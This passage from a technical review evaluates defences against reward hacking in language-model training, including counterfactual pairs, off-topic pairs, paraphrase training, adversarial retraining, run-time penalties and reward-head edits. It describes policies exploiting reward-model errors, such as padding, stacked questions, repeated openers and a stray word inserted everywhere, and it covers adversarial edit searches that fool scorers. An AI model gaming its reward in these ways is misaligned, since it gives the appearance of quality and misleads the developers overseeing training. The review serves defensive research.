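The ordinary reward model penalised all three alterations, the first two severely. After retraining with REFORM, the model scored the wordy and repetitive versions higher than the originals. This counts as robustness in this test, but it would encourage a policy to pad its answers. Three hand-picked responses cannot show whether this happens in general.

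The examples also give reason to doubt the labels. The wordy version, about whether the burka is offensive, reads more like a padded question than an answer, and many people would prefer the original rejected response. In all three examples the rewriting also changed the prompt, and scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. If the whole test set was built this way, some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from the changed prompts.

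Pathmanathan and Huang anticipate the objection that a reward model that tolerates odd text might encourage a policy to write it. They reply that the starting policy should determine things like readability and punctuation, and that training keeps the new policy close to the starting one. This is a reasonable answer for garbled words, which the starting policy rarely writes, but a weaker one for length, because any chat model can easily write a longer answer.

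They also report that REFORM removes spurious correlations, based partly on reading responses whose scores had changed. For example, the score of an ordinary factual description of crack cocaine rose from −19.6 to 6.1. But they don't identify the feature that lowered the original score, and separately trained reward models have no common zero point, so the two scores can't be compared directly. The score of a list of tips for robbing a gas station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8. To show that a correlation had disappeared, they would need to vary one feature of a response and compare how much each model's score changes.

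### Pairs that isolate a feature

Other methods choose their training pairs to teach the reward model what to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call theirs Crome. They distinguish causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, which make an answer better, from spurious ones, which only tend to accompany better answers. The methods differ in what they vary and what they try to keep fixed:

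| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What the reward model learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual retraining (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | One named feature of the rejected response | The chosen response and, ideally, the rest of the rejected one | Score the chosen response higher |
| RRM | The prompt for which a response was written | The text of each response | Prefer a response that fits the prompt |
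| Crome, causal pairs | One aspect of quality | As much of the rest as the rewriting allows | Score the better version higher |
| Crome, neutral pairs | The prompt, replaced with an unrelated one | Both responses | Treat the responses as tied |
| Paraphrase training (Wu and colleagues) | The wording of a response | The prompt, the rating and, ideally, the meaning | Give both versions similar scores |

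Bharadwaj and colleagues select training pairs in which neither response has the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and keep the original label. The label is fairly likely to remain correct because the response was already rejected without the feature. They fine-tune the reward model on these pairs and examples from Chatbot Arena, which are meant to keep the data fairly close to ordinary responses.

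The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the response with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 test pairs per feature, the three smaller changes amount to three to five pairs for an average reward model, so they could be due to chance. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed.

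Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models did not favour lists or flattery more than people did. Their training pairs would be expected to cause overcorrection, because the response with the feature always loses. If the list is chosen in 65.5% of 100 ordinary pairs that differ in list structure, adding about 31 pairs in which the list always loses lowers its success rate to 50%. Adding 100 lowers it to 33%, which trains the reward model to penalise lists. The number of pairs the developer adds, rather than what people want, determines how far the preference falls.

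It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new pairs, because the Arena examples may have helped by themselves. A language model wrote both the training and the test versions, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise how it writes when asked to be vague or technical. Vague and technical answers written by people would be a harder test.

### Responses placed under the wrong prompt

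A developer can write training pairs to counter a feature only after somebody has noticed it. RRM and Crome avoid this restriction by reusing whole responses with other prompts, which carries over their length, formatting and any quirks.

In RRM, Liu, Xiong and colleagues add comparisons in which a response loses because it answers a different question. If they match responses to prompts at random, the longer response should win about half of these comparisons. If length predicts 60% of the original labels and the dataset grows eightfold, as it does in the comparison with REFORM, length predicts only about 51% of all labels, so a reward model gains much less by relying on it.

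This reduces the reward model's reliance on length less than the figure suggests. Off-topic responses are easy to detect, so the model soon scores the on-topic response in each pair far higher, and the pair then has almost no further effect on the weight given to length. The difficult original pairs, where length still helps, continue to affect that weight.

Crome's neutral pairs put two answers under a question that neither addresses, and so remove relevance as a way to tell them apart. Their loss is

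−½ · log σ(Δ) − ½ · log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest at Δ = 0, so any bonus for length or formatting costs something. (The combined loss that Srivastava and colleagues print has an extra minus sign, which would push the scores apart.) In the example with 60 of 100 labels, adding an equal number of neutral pairs moves the best length bonus from 0.405 to log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The bonus is halved, without anyone having named length as a problem.

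The calculation assumes that the reward model applies the same length bonus to all answers. A large neural network could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but keep the bonus for relevant answers, the ones that matter in policy training. Researchers therefore have to measure whether learning to ignore length in off-topic pairs also reduces the bonus for relevant answers.

Training on the neutral pairs alone would also be harmful, because a reward model could satisfy them by scoring everything equally. Crome therefore adds causal pairs. To make them, a large language model identifies the relevant aspects of quality and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. This makes the method slightly adversarial, although the reward model's errors determine only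 which pairs are kept, not how they are written.

They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI rather than people. In one set of runs, the models started from Gemma-2-9B-IT and judged two responses together instead of scoring each separately. The table shows these models' accuracy in percent on RewardBench, its Chat Hard subset and reWordBench, an altered version of RewardBench. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed it.

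| Training | RewardBench | Chat Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61 | 63.38 | 59.97 |
| RRM | 82.53 | 72.04 | 64.68 |
| Crome | 85.15 | 68.75 | 67.90 |

Crome has the highest accuracy on altered pairs, but it is also more accurate on the original ones. Accuracy drops between the original and altered pairs by 20.6 points with ordinary training, 17.9 with RRM and 17.3 with Crome. Most of the gain in robustness therefore came with RRM, which needs no rewriting.

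RRM also raised Chat Hard accuracy by 7 to 13 points in all six combinations of starting model and training method in the main experiments. Adv-RM gained less than 3 points on the same subset, although it used a different starting model and training data. RRM suits this subset because it trains the reward model to reject responses that don't address the prompt. Crome beat RRM on Chat Hard in only three of the six combinations, and its largest advantage over RRM was usually in Safety.

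Srivastava and colleagues also trained models on the causal pairs alone. These models did worse than every version that was also trained on some kind of neutral pair, so teaching a reward model what makes an answer good does not by itself teach it to ignore everything else.

None of these results directly measures the preference for length. Most alterations in reWordBench apply to both responses, for example by adding the same meaningless sentence to each. A reward model that gives 0.4 points for every hundred words then adds the same amount to both scores, so their order doesn't change. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs would be a better test, but Srivastava and colleagues did not use them.

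### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues aim at wording. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses to open-ended prompts. Their reward model learns to predict a rating s instead of a preference, and for a response y with paraphrase ỹ its loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

Suppose the rating is 3 and the reward model scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.8. The first term of the loss is 0.04 and the second is 1.6, so training mostly pushes the two scores together. As a control, Wu and colleagues trained another reward model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data with the rating s. For the same scores, its loss would be only 0.08. Comparing the two models separates the effect of having more text from the effect of penalizing unequal scores.

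The next table compares ordinary training with paraphrase training. Its figures are percentages, and the "fall" is how much accuracy drops when Wu and colleagues alter the pairs.

| Category | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
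| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs on Chat Hard, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell, and accuracy on altered pairs fell too. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs measures quality better, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. By that measure, the method helped in three of the four categories.

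The control model fell 12.9 points on Chat Hard, about halfway between the other two models. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 67.5%, so most of the accuracy lost on those pairs came from training on paraphrases at all, and only about a point came from requiring equal scores. Some paraphrases may have changed the quality of the answer. Srivastava and colleagues raise this concern about paraphrases in general, since a rewrite meant to change only the style can also change the content.

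Paraphrase training did not consistently make the reward model less sensitive to paraphrases. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased the test pairs, the training reduced the loss in accuracy from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in Safety. The loss hardly changed in Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4, and grew in Reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. When two answers differ only subtly, paraphrasing can reverse their ranking even if, after training, it changes their scores only slightly.

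Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of 64 responses, and in some runs fine-tuned the policy on those selections. Responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained reward model beat those obtained with the ordinary one up to 59% of the time. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, and no people checked its judgments. The overall result held under stricter control for length, so the judge's known preference for long answers probably does not explain the wins.

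## Whether protection extends to failures that were not trained on

Training against a named feature can stop a reward model from overrating it, but a policy can exploit anything else the reward model overrates. Adversarial training would be far more valuable if correcting some errors also corrected others that nobody has found yet. Under the patching hypothesis, training fixes only the failures it covers, and a new search then finds different ones as easily as before.

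The words "just as easily" make the hypothesis testable. Suppose a search that swaps words needs 50 steps on average to fool a reward model, and developers then train the model on misspellings. If the hypothesis is right, the word-swap search still needs about 50 steps. If it needs 100, the training gives some wider protection, but a longer search still succeeds. If it needs 500, the protection extends well beyond misspellings.

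The test needs a new search for adversarial responses against the retrained reward model. Reusing the old responses is not enough, because many extreme errors are specific to one model. Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and attacks did not transfer at all between the two Nemotron models. In their simulation, even R₁ and R₂, which differed only in the order of their training data, gave sharply different scores to the opponent's responses. A third model trained on the same data would probably score many of those responses low too, without any adversarial training.

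### The counselling experiment

Baldo and colleagues ran a new search of this kind by training a 35-billion-parameter language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Another language model read the replies during training and listed bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. It found 20, most of them kinds of padding, such as asking several questions at once or repeating the client's words at length. The researchers then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 added pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits and the chosen reply showed none.

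Baldo and colleagues measured quality independently of the reward model using MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6. With the original reward model, the policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while its reward-model score kept rising. With the retrained reward model, the MindEval score also rose and then fell. A new search for bad habits found 15, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20.

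This is the most direct evidence for the patching hypothesis, but the two lists overlap more than that description suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both, and "Excessive reflective restatement before question" on the first list is nearly identical to "Excessive restatement before question" on the second. Roughly six to ten of the 15 habits on the second list resemble one on the first. Titles are also a poor guide to which habits are new, since the second list includes asking several questions at once under two different names.

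If old habits returned, the retraining did not fix even the failures it targeted, which would be a worse result than patching. This may have happened because the old reward model already ordered many of the new pairs correctly. The chosen replies all came from the top quarter of its scores, and such a reply outscores a randomly picked one 87.5% of the time. The old model probably ordered a smaller share of these pairs correctly, because the habits were found among high-scoring replies. Adv-RM avoids this problem by adding only pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

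Some of the 15 habits look new, and two are nearly the opposite of the old ones. These two are ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night." and signing off with a brief, generic line. The retraining may have caused these failures. If the longer reply lost in most of the new pairs, the reward model could have learned to overrate short replies.

The experiment covers one domain and one retraining. The old reward model and an LLM judge determined the new labels. Baldo and colleagues plot the MindEval scores for the retrained model but don't tabulate them, and they don't report whether the decline began later or was smaller than before. The result therefore shows that the reward model could still be exploited after retraining, but not that it was as easy to exploit as before.

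Counting the original 20 habits in the new policy's replies would show whether retraining the reward model patched the old errors or failed to fix them. Baldo and colleagues report this count for the policy trained on the original reward model, but not for the new policy, which was trained on the retrained one. More than 90% of the original policy's replies showed at least one of the habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

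### Penalties written during policy training

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new ways to exploit any corrected reward model. Their alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score while the policy trains:

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that apply to y).

Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. Each response is marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. The model looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring responses share and describes it in a sentence or two. The flaw must appear under at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the list of penalties. A penalty is dropped once none of the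 sampled responses triggers it.

The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. MindEval scores run from 1 to 6, and the creative-writing benchmark runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
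| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping training early would recover much of the loss from overoptimisation, but a developer would need a trusted benchmark to know when to stop. The best policy trained with Dynalize still scored higher than a policy stopped at the right time.

All these grades come from language models, and GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results. Two other LLM judges also scored Dynalize higher in counselling, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on the MindEval criterion that rewards natural replies without templates or repeated phrases. The instructions for writing penalties mention templated structure and formulaic openings, so this criterion partly measures faults that the penalties were meant to suppress. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

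Dynalize's penalties are also patches, but they are added before the policy has fully exploited an error. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew to about 60% with the reward model alone. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty covered it. Dynalize kept adding penalties until late in training, with six of the 20 counselling penalties added after step 150 and the last at step 187 of 200. But several late penalties closely resemble earlier ones, including two about over-explaining how a technique works, so the list covers fewer than 20 distinct flaws.

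Each habit seems to have added very little to the reward-model score. Late in training, the Dynalize policy scored 0.92 and the other policy 1.00. Avoiding more than two habits per reply therefore lowered the Dynalize policy's score by only 0.08 points in total, unless the policy made up the loss by exploiting errors that no penalty covered. Policy training magnifies even small bonuses, but Adv-RM's strict filter would probably miss errors this small.

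### Which training protects against which edits

Tamber and colleagues tested more directly whether protection transfers between kinds of failure. They attacked the reward models trained with a single method, at three strengths, using every kind of edit. For each training method and kind of edit, they calculated the rank correlation between training strength and resistance. A correlation of 1 means that stronger training always went with more resistance, and 0 means no consistent trend. Resistance to inserted sentences is measured by how rarely the insertion raises the score, and resistance to swaps and other edits by the number of steps the search needs. Positive numbers in every column of the table mean that stronger training went with better protection, so the signs in the last column are reversed from the original.

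| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

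A high correlation shows that protection grows steadily with training strength, but the protection may still be small. The next table therefore gives attack success rates, in percent, for models trained at medium strength.

| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
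| Character and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The patching hypothesis fails for the first two kinds of edit. At high strength, training on character and word edits reduced the success of gradient-guided swaps to 70.0%. Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success of character and word edits to 30.3%, almost as low as the 29.7% from training on those edits directly. Both kinds of edit usually turn text into nonsense, so a reward model that has learned not to reward nonsense should resist both. Protection seems to depend more on what the edited text looks like than on how the search found it.

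Masked-language-model swaps, which leave the text much more readable, are a harder case. They still succeeded against the combined model 97.0% of the time, but the search took 83 steps on average instead of 49. After the strongest training on gradient-guided swaps, the search took 140 steps and succeeded 89.7% of the time. That is nearly three times as long, which contradicts the strict hypothesis, but the search still usually succeeded, even if some of the swaps were harmless.

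Protection against inserted sentences mostly requires training on them. Inserted sentences rarely raised the ordinary reward model's score, so other kinds of training had little room to help. The pattern is clearer in rerankers. Inserted sentences raised the ordinary reranker's score 21.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% after training on character and word edits and 0.2% after training on inserted sentences.

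Transfer in the other direction depended on the model. Training on inserted sentences reduced the success rate of character and word edits against the reward model from 93.3% to 85.0%, but the rate against the reranker rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Results from one kind of scoring model therefore may not apply to another.

None of the attacks in these tables resembles the habits that Baldo and colleagues found. Little protection carried over from nonsense to readable swaps, so there is no strong reason to expect it to extend to ordinary fluent answers.

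### How search budgets change the result

A success rate can also be low because the attack's search stopped too early. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. They used character and word edits to attack an ordinary retriever and one trained at high strength on those same edits. The smaller of their two searches kept 8 versions of a passage and made 8 variants of each at every step, for up to 128 steps, or about 8,000 variants in total. The larger search, which they also used on reward models, made up to about 131,000.

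| Retriever | Success with the smaller search | Success with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training seems to prevent seven out of eight otherwise successful attacks with the smaller search, but only about one in five with the larger one. Both results are for the same retriever and the kind of attack it was trained on.

A simple calculation shows why the two results don't conflict. Suppose each step of a search has a fixed chance h of fooling the reward model, so the chance of success within n steps is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Let h be 1% for an ordinary reward model and 0.1% for an adversarially trained one. The success rates are then 72% and 12% after 128 steps, 99% and 40% after 512, and above 99% for both after 5,000. The adversarially trained model is ten times as hard to fool at each step, but the success rate after any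 one number of steps doesn't show this. A comparison of reward models should therefore report how much search each one withstands.

The average step counts in Tamber and colleagues' results come closer to such a measure, but they count each failed attack as 512 steps, no matter how many more it would have needed. For gradient-guided swaps, the average rose from 94 steps with ordinary training to 272 with the combined method. Among successful attacks alone, it roughly doubled, from about 73 to 141. The true increase over all attacks is larger than the reported one by an unknown amount.

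Policy training spreads its responses across many prompts. Baldo and colleagues' policies generated 512 responses at each of 200 steps, about 102,000 in total, which is fewer than the larger search can try on a single text. They generated 16 responses at a time for each prompt, far too few to find the exact wording that fools a reward model on that prompt. However, the policy learns from all prompts together and can pick up any habit that raises scores on many of them. In creative writing, almost all stories from the policy trained on the reward model alone eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model's resistance to a long search on one response may be weak evidence that it resists habits like this.

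### Repeated attacks on Adv-RM models

Bukharin and colleagues' repeated attacks seem to contradict the patching hypothesis. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, new opponents became less successful as the reward model was retrained, and their attacks no longer worked after two rounds. If retraining had only replaced old errors with new ones that were equally easy to find, the later opponents should have done as well as the first.

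The result is stronger evidence than a failed replay of old attacks would be, because each opponent could generate any text. But an opponent could succeed only where two reward models disagreed, so no round could find errors that both models shared. Bukharin and colleagues do not say whether they retrained R₂. If R₂ was trained on the same adversarial pairs, the two models would disagree less often, and the attack could fail even where both were wrong.

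An opponent trained by reinforcement learning can also miss an error because it never writes a response that triggers it. Suppose the retrained reward model still has a serious error, but the opponent initially triggers it only once in a million responses. In a training run of 100,000 responses, the chance that the opponent triggers the error at least once is just under 10%. If it never does, training has no successful response to reinforce. An opponent that started from a different language model might trigger the same error much more often.

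Two rounds of Adv-RM therefore protect a reward model against Adv-RM, at least with the resources Bukharin and colleagues used. Testing for wider protection would require attacks that work differently. Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not test the retrained models against standard attacks such as word swaps. The gibberish attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues would be another suitable test, because it doesn't depend on a second reward model. If a model trained with Adv-RM also resisted that attack, the case against the patching hypothesis would be much stronger.

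### Removing directions from the reward head

Other methods try to reduce errors by changing how the reward model computes its score. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit only the final layer, which they call the reward head. This layer computes the score as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, and w holds the weight for each number.

For each kind of failure, HARVE takes pairs in which the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above a good one. It averages the difference in h between the bad and the good response and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that represents what the reward model is wrongly rewarding. With one kind of failure, the new weights are

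w_new = w − α(w · v)v.

For several kinds of failure, HARVE removes the part of w that lies in the space their directions span. If w · v is 0.4, an edit with α = 1 reduces it to zero, so the direction no longer affects the reward. With α = 1.25 it becomes −0.1, and with α = 2.5 it becomes −0.6. Liu and colleagues selected values of α between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight reward models they edited, so every edited model penalises what it used to reward. This could cause the same overcorrection as adding too many training pairs in which the response with a particular feature always loses.

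Liu and colleagues tested HARVE on a new benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. Two lawyers prepared most of the good responses with the help of language models, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each to introduce one flaw, such as invented authority or a missing caveat. The good and bad versions of these professional responses are almost the same length. For each reward model, they estimated directions from the three or four professional categories on which it did worst. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on a mixture of one benchmark pair to every five general preference pairs.

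The averages below, in percentage points, come from the individual scores that they list for the eight models.

| Method | Gain in targeted categories | Gain in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| HARVE | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.3 | 2.2 |

Liu and colleagues give a smaller average for HARVE's targeted gain, 21.1 points, which doesn't match their table. They also state that scores in the other categories rose for all eight models, but the table shows declines for three, by up to 1.9 points. On these figures, HARVE fixes the targeted failures much better than fine-tuning does, but hardly any of its gain extends to other failures, whereas a larger share of fine-tuning's gain does.

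HARVE also raised the average score on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. The average gain in the table is 5.3 points, about half of it from one model that gained 20.7. The improvement is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why the gains are narrow. They estimated a direction for general style by comparing long and short good responses. This direction overlapped considerably with the failure directions, but removing it alone lowered accuracy in the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full failure directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points. The failures therefore don't seem to come from one general preference for elaborate writing that a single edit could remove.

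HARVE removes a few directions from a representation that usually has thousands, so a new search could still exploit errors in the remaining ones. Whether it would find them quickly depends on which representations real responses can produce. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by training a policy on the edited reward models, but they did not.

### Methods that need no examples of failure

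Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation can be used without knowing what the failures are. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) traces poor performance on unfamiliar data to large differences in the length of the vector h. A response's score is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. If w has length 1 and the cosine is 0.1, a response with an h of length 10 scores 1, while one with an h of length 40 scores 4. An unfamiliar response can therefore receive an extreme score just because its h is long.

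The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't directly prevent extreme scores, because it depends only on differences between scores. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. A single very high score makes the sum large, so training pulls it down. But the penalty doesn't rule out every extreme score, because scores such as 9 and −9 sum to zero.

They distinguish four tests of a reward model:

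- **Familiar prompts and response models.** New responses to the training prompts, written by the same language models as the training data.
- **New prompts.** The same language models respond to prompts that were not in training.
- **New response models.** Other language models respond to the training prompts.
- **Both new.** Other language models respond to new prompts.

Hong and colleagues report that the penalty improved robustness in all four tests, with a gold reward model supplying the true preferences. They also report that it raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5% when they used stronger data and models. When they trained a policy on the resulting reward model, its responses to the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark were 40% shorter and its win rate rose by 7%. The penalty contains no information about length, so the shorter responses suggest that it reduced a failure nobody had targeted.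 But the four tests use responses that language models wrote without trying to fool the reward model, so better results on them don't show that it would withstand an adversarial search.

Another approach gives the reward model more information about why a response is good or bad. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two outputs. One learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other predicts separate ratings for several attributes of a response. Both outputs use the same internal representation, so what the network learns from the ratings can also affect the preference score.

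Suppose a long answer with a factual error loses to a short, correct one. The preference label doesn't show whether raters objected to the length or the error. If they also rated the long answer low for correctness and high for detail, training on those ratings encourages the network to represent the two properties separately. It can then learn from other pairs that raters sometimes like detail.

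Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that existing defences against reward hacking struggle when the test data differ from the training data, and that adding attribute ratings helps. They also report that training on preference pairs and ratings together allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Good attribute ratings are scarce, so models trained on ratings alone are often weak, and the preference pairs compensate for this. But ratings can only separate properties that someone thought to rate. A correctness rating would help with a confident false claim, but a habit such as opening every reply with "Okay" might not affect any of the ratings.

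## Whether policies trained on the result are better

The most direct test of adversarial training is the quality of the policies trained on the retrained reward models. This test can also reveal gains that don't show up on held-out pairs, because a policy moves toward responses that are rare in the test set. Suppose one response in a thousand has a certain habit, and a reward model scores those responses one point too high. Correcting this error changes the order of at most about 0.2% of test pairs. But training a policy on the uncorrected scores with β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of the habit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so that it appears in about 96% of responses.

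*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes policy tests as expensive and noisy, and warns that their outcome may depend on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other choices unrelated to the reward model.

In three studies, policies trained on adversarially trained reward models did slightly better than policies trained on ordinary ones. Language models or a gold reward model made all of these comparisons, so it is not known whether people would notice the difference.

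### More training steps before quality falls

Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the scores of different reward models. In their simulation, they measured quality by gold reward and repeated each run with three random seeds. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model were best after 50 steps. Policies trained with Adv-RM reached a best gold reward that was only slightly higher, and they showed little reward hacking afterwards.

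The pattern was similar with reward models trained on the real preference labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model was best after 80 steps, while the policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored responses to 128 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

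A longer period of good performance during training helps most when a developer has no trusted benchmark to show when to stop, because it reduces the harm from stopping at the wrong time.

A policy trained for more steps has not necessarily moved further from where it started. Suppose quality begins to fall once the KL divergence from the starting policy reaches 20. This happens after 80 steps if the divergence grows by 0.25 per step, and after 200 if it grows by 0.1. Both reward models fail at the same divergence, even though the second run lasts 2.5 times as many steps. Plotting quality against divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would show whether Adv-RM lets the policy move further before quality falls or only makes it move more slowly.

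The responses of the simulated Adv-RM policies also showed little of the growth in length that often comes with reward hacking, although the search does not target length. The adversarial responses may have been long, in which case training the reward model to reject them would reduce the extra reward it gives for length. The policies may also have moved away from the starting policy more slowly, which would also limit growth in length.

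### Ensembles and responses from other prompts

An ensemble uses several reward models together and needs no adversarial responses. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with two versions. One trains the policy on the mean of the scores, and the other on

mean − λ · (standard deviation),

which lowers the reward when the models disagree. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

In the earlier example, two reward models score an answer with gibberish in the middle at 0.6 and −1.7, and an ordinary good answer at 0.5 and 0.4. Only the first model scores the gibberish answer higher. The mean scores are −0.55 and 0.45, so the ensemble ranks the good answer higher without any search or retraining. With λ = 0.5, the rewards become −1.13 and 0.43, which widens the gap.

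In the simulation, Adv-RM did at least as well as both ensembles, and on the real preference data its training was more stable than theirs. Earlier studies that Bukharin and colleagues cite found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. One reason may be that disagreement barely predicts quality among ordinary responses, so penalising it adds noise to most of the rewards. Like Adv-RM, ensembles cannot correct an error that all their members share.

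An ensemble has to run every member on every response during policy training, while Adv-RM does its extra computation beforehand and then runs a single reward model.

RRM, which adds responses written for other prompts to the reward model's training data, was a stronger baseline. Bukharin and colleagues tried it with two, three and five times the original amount of data and found training with Adv-RM much more stable. Adv-RM adds only around 1,000 pairs per round, so the amount of extra data can't explain its advantage. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial search, because the two methods also pair and label responses differently. They could be combined, since RRM trains the reward model to penalize irrelevant responses and Adv-RM trains it to penalize the strange ones that the search finds.

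### A small lead in direct comparisons

Tamber and colleagues compared the finished policies directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 8-billion-parameter reward models with and without their combined adversarial training, using two strengths of KL penalty. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts from two public benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard, presenting each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

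The table gives the results in percent. "Medium" and "high" are the strengths of adversarial training, and "ordinary" means none.

| Reward model used | Opponent | β | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Starting policy | 0.01 | 55.5 | 5.3 | 39.2 |
| Medium | Starting policy | 0.01 | 57.5 | 4.1 | 38.4 |
| High | Starting policy | 0.01 | 57.7 | 5.0 | 37.3 |
| Ordinary | Starting policy | 0.02 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 40.3 |
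| Medium | Starting policy | 0.02 | 55.4 | 7.2 | 37.4 |
| High | Starting policy | 0.02 | 55.1 | 7.8 | 37.1 |
| Medium | Policy from ordinary model | 0.01 | 46.3 | 11.1 | 42.6 |
| High | Policy from ordinary model | 0.01 | 46.5 | 11.0 | 42.5 |
| Medium | Policy from ordinary model | 0.02 | 46.1 | 14.0 | 39.9 |
| High | Policy from ordinary model | 0.02 | 45.8 | 15.3 | 38.9 |

RLHF with the ordinary reward model accounts for most of the improvement over the starting policy. With β = 0.01, the resulting policy wins against the starting policy 16.3 percentage points more often than it loses, and medium adversarial training raises this margin to 19.1 points. With β = 0.02, the margin rises from 12.2 to 18.0 points.

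Tamber and colleagues report that all four leads over the ordinary reward model's policy are statistically significant. Their test uses the judge's graded scores, which contain more information than wins and losses. On a simple count of wins and losses, the medium-strength lead of 3.7 points at β = 0.01 is about 1.7 standard errors, and the lead of 6.2 points at β = 0.02 is about 2.8 standard errors. Both calculations account for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs.

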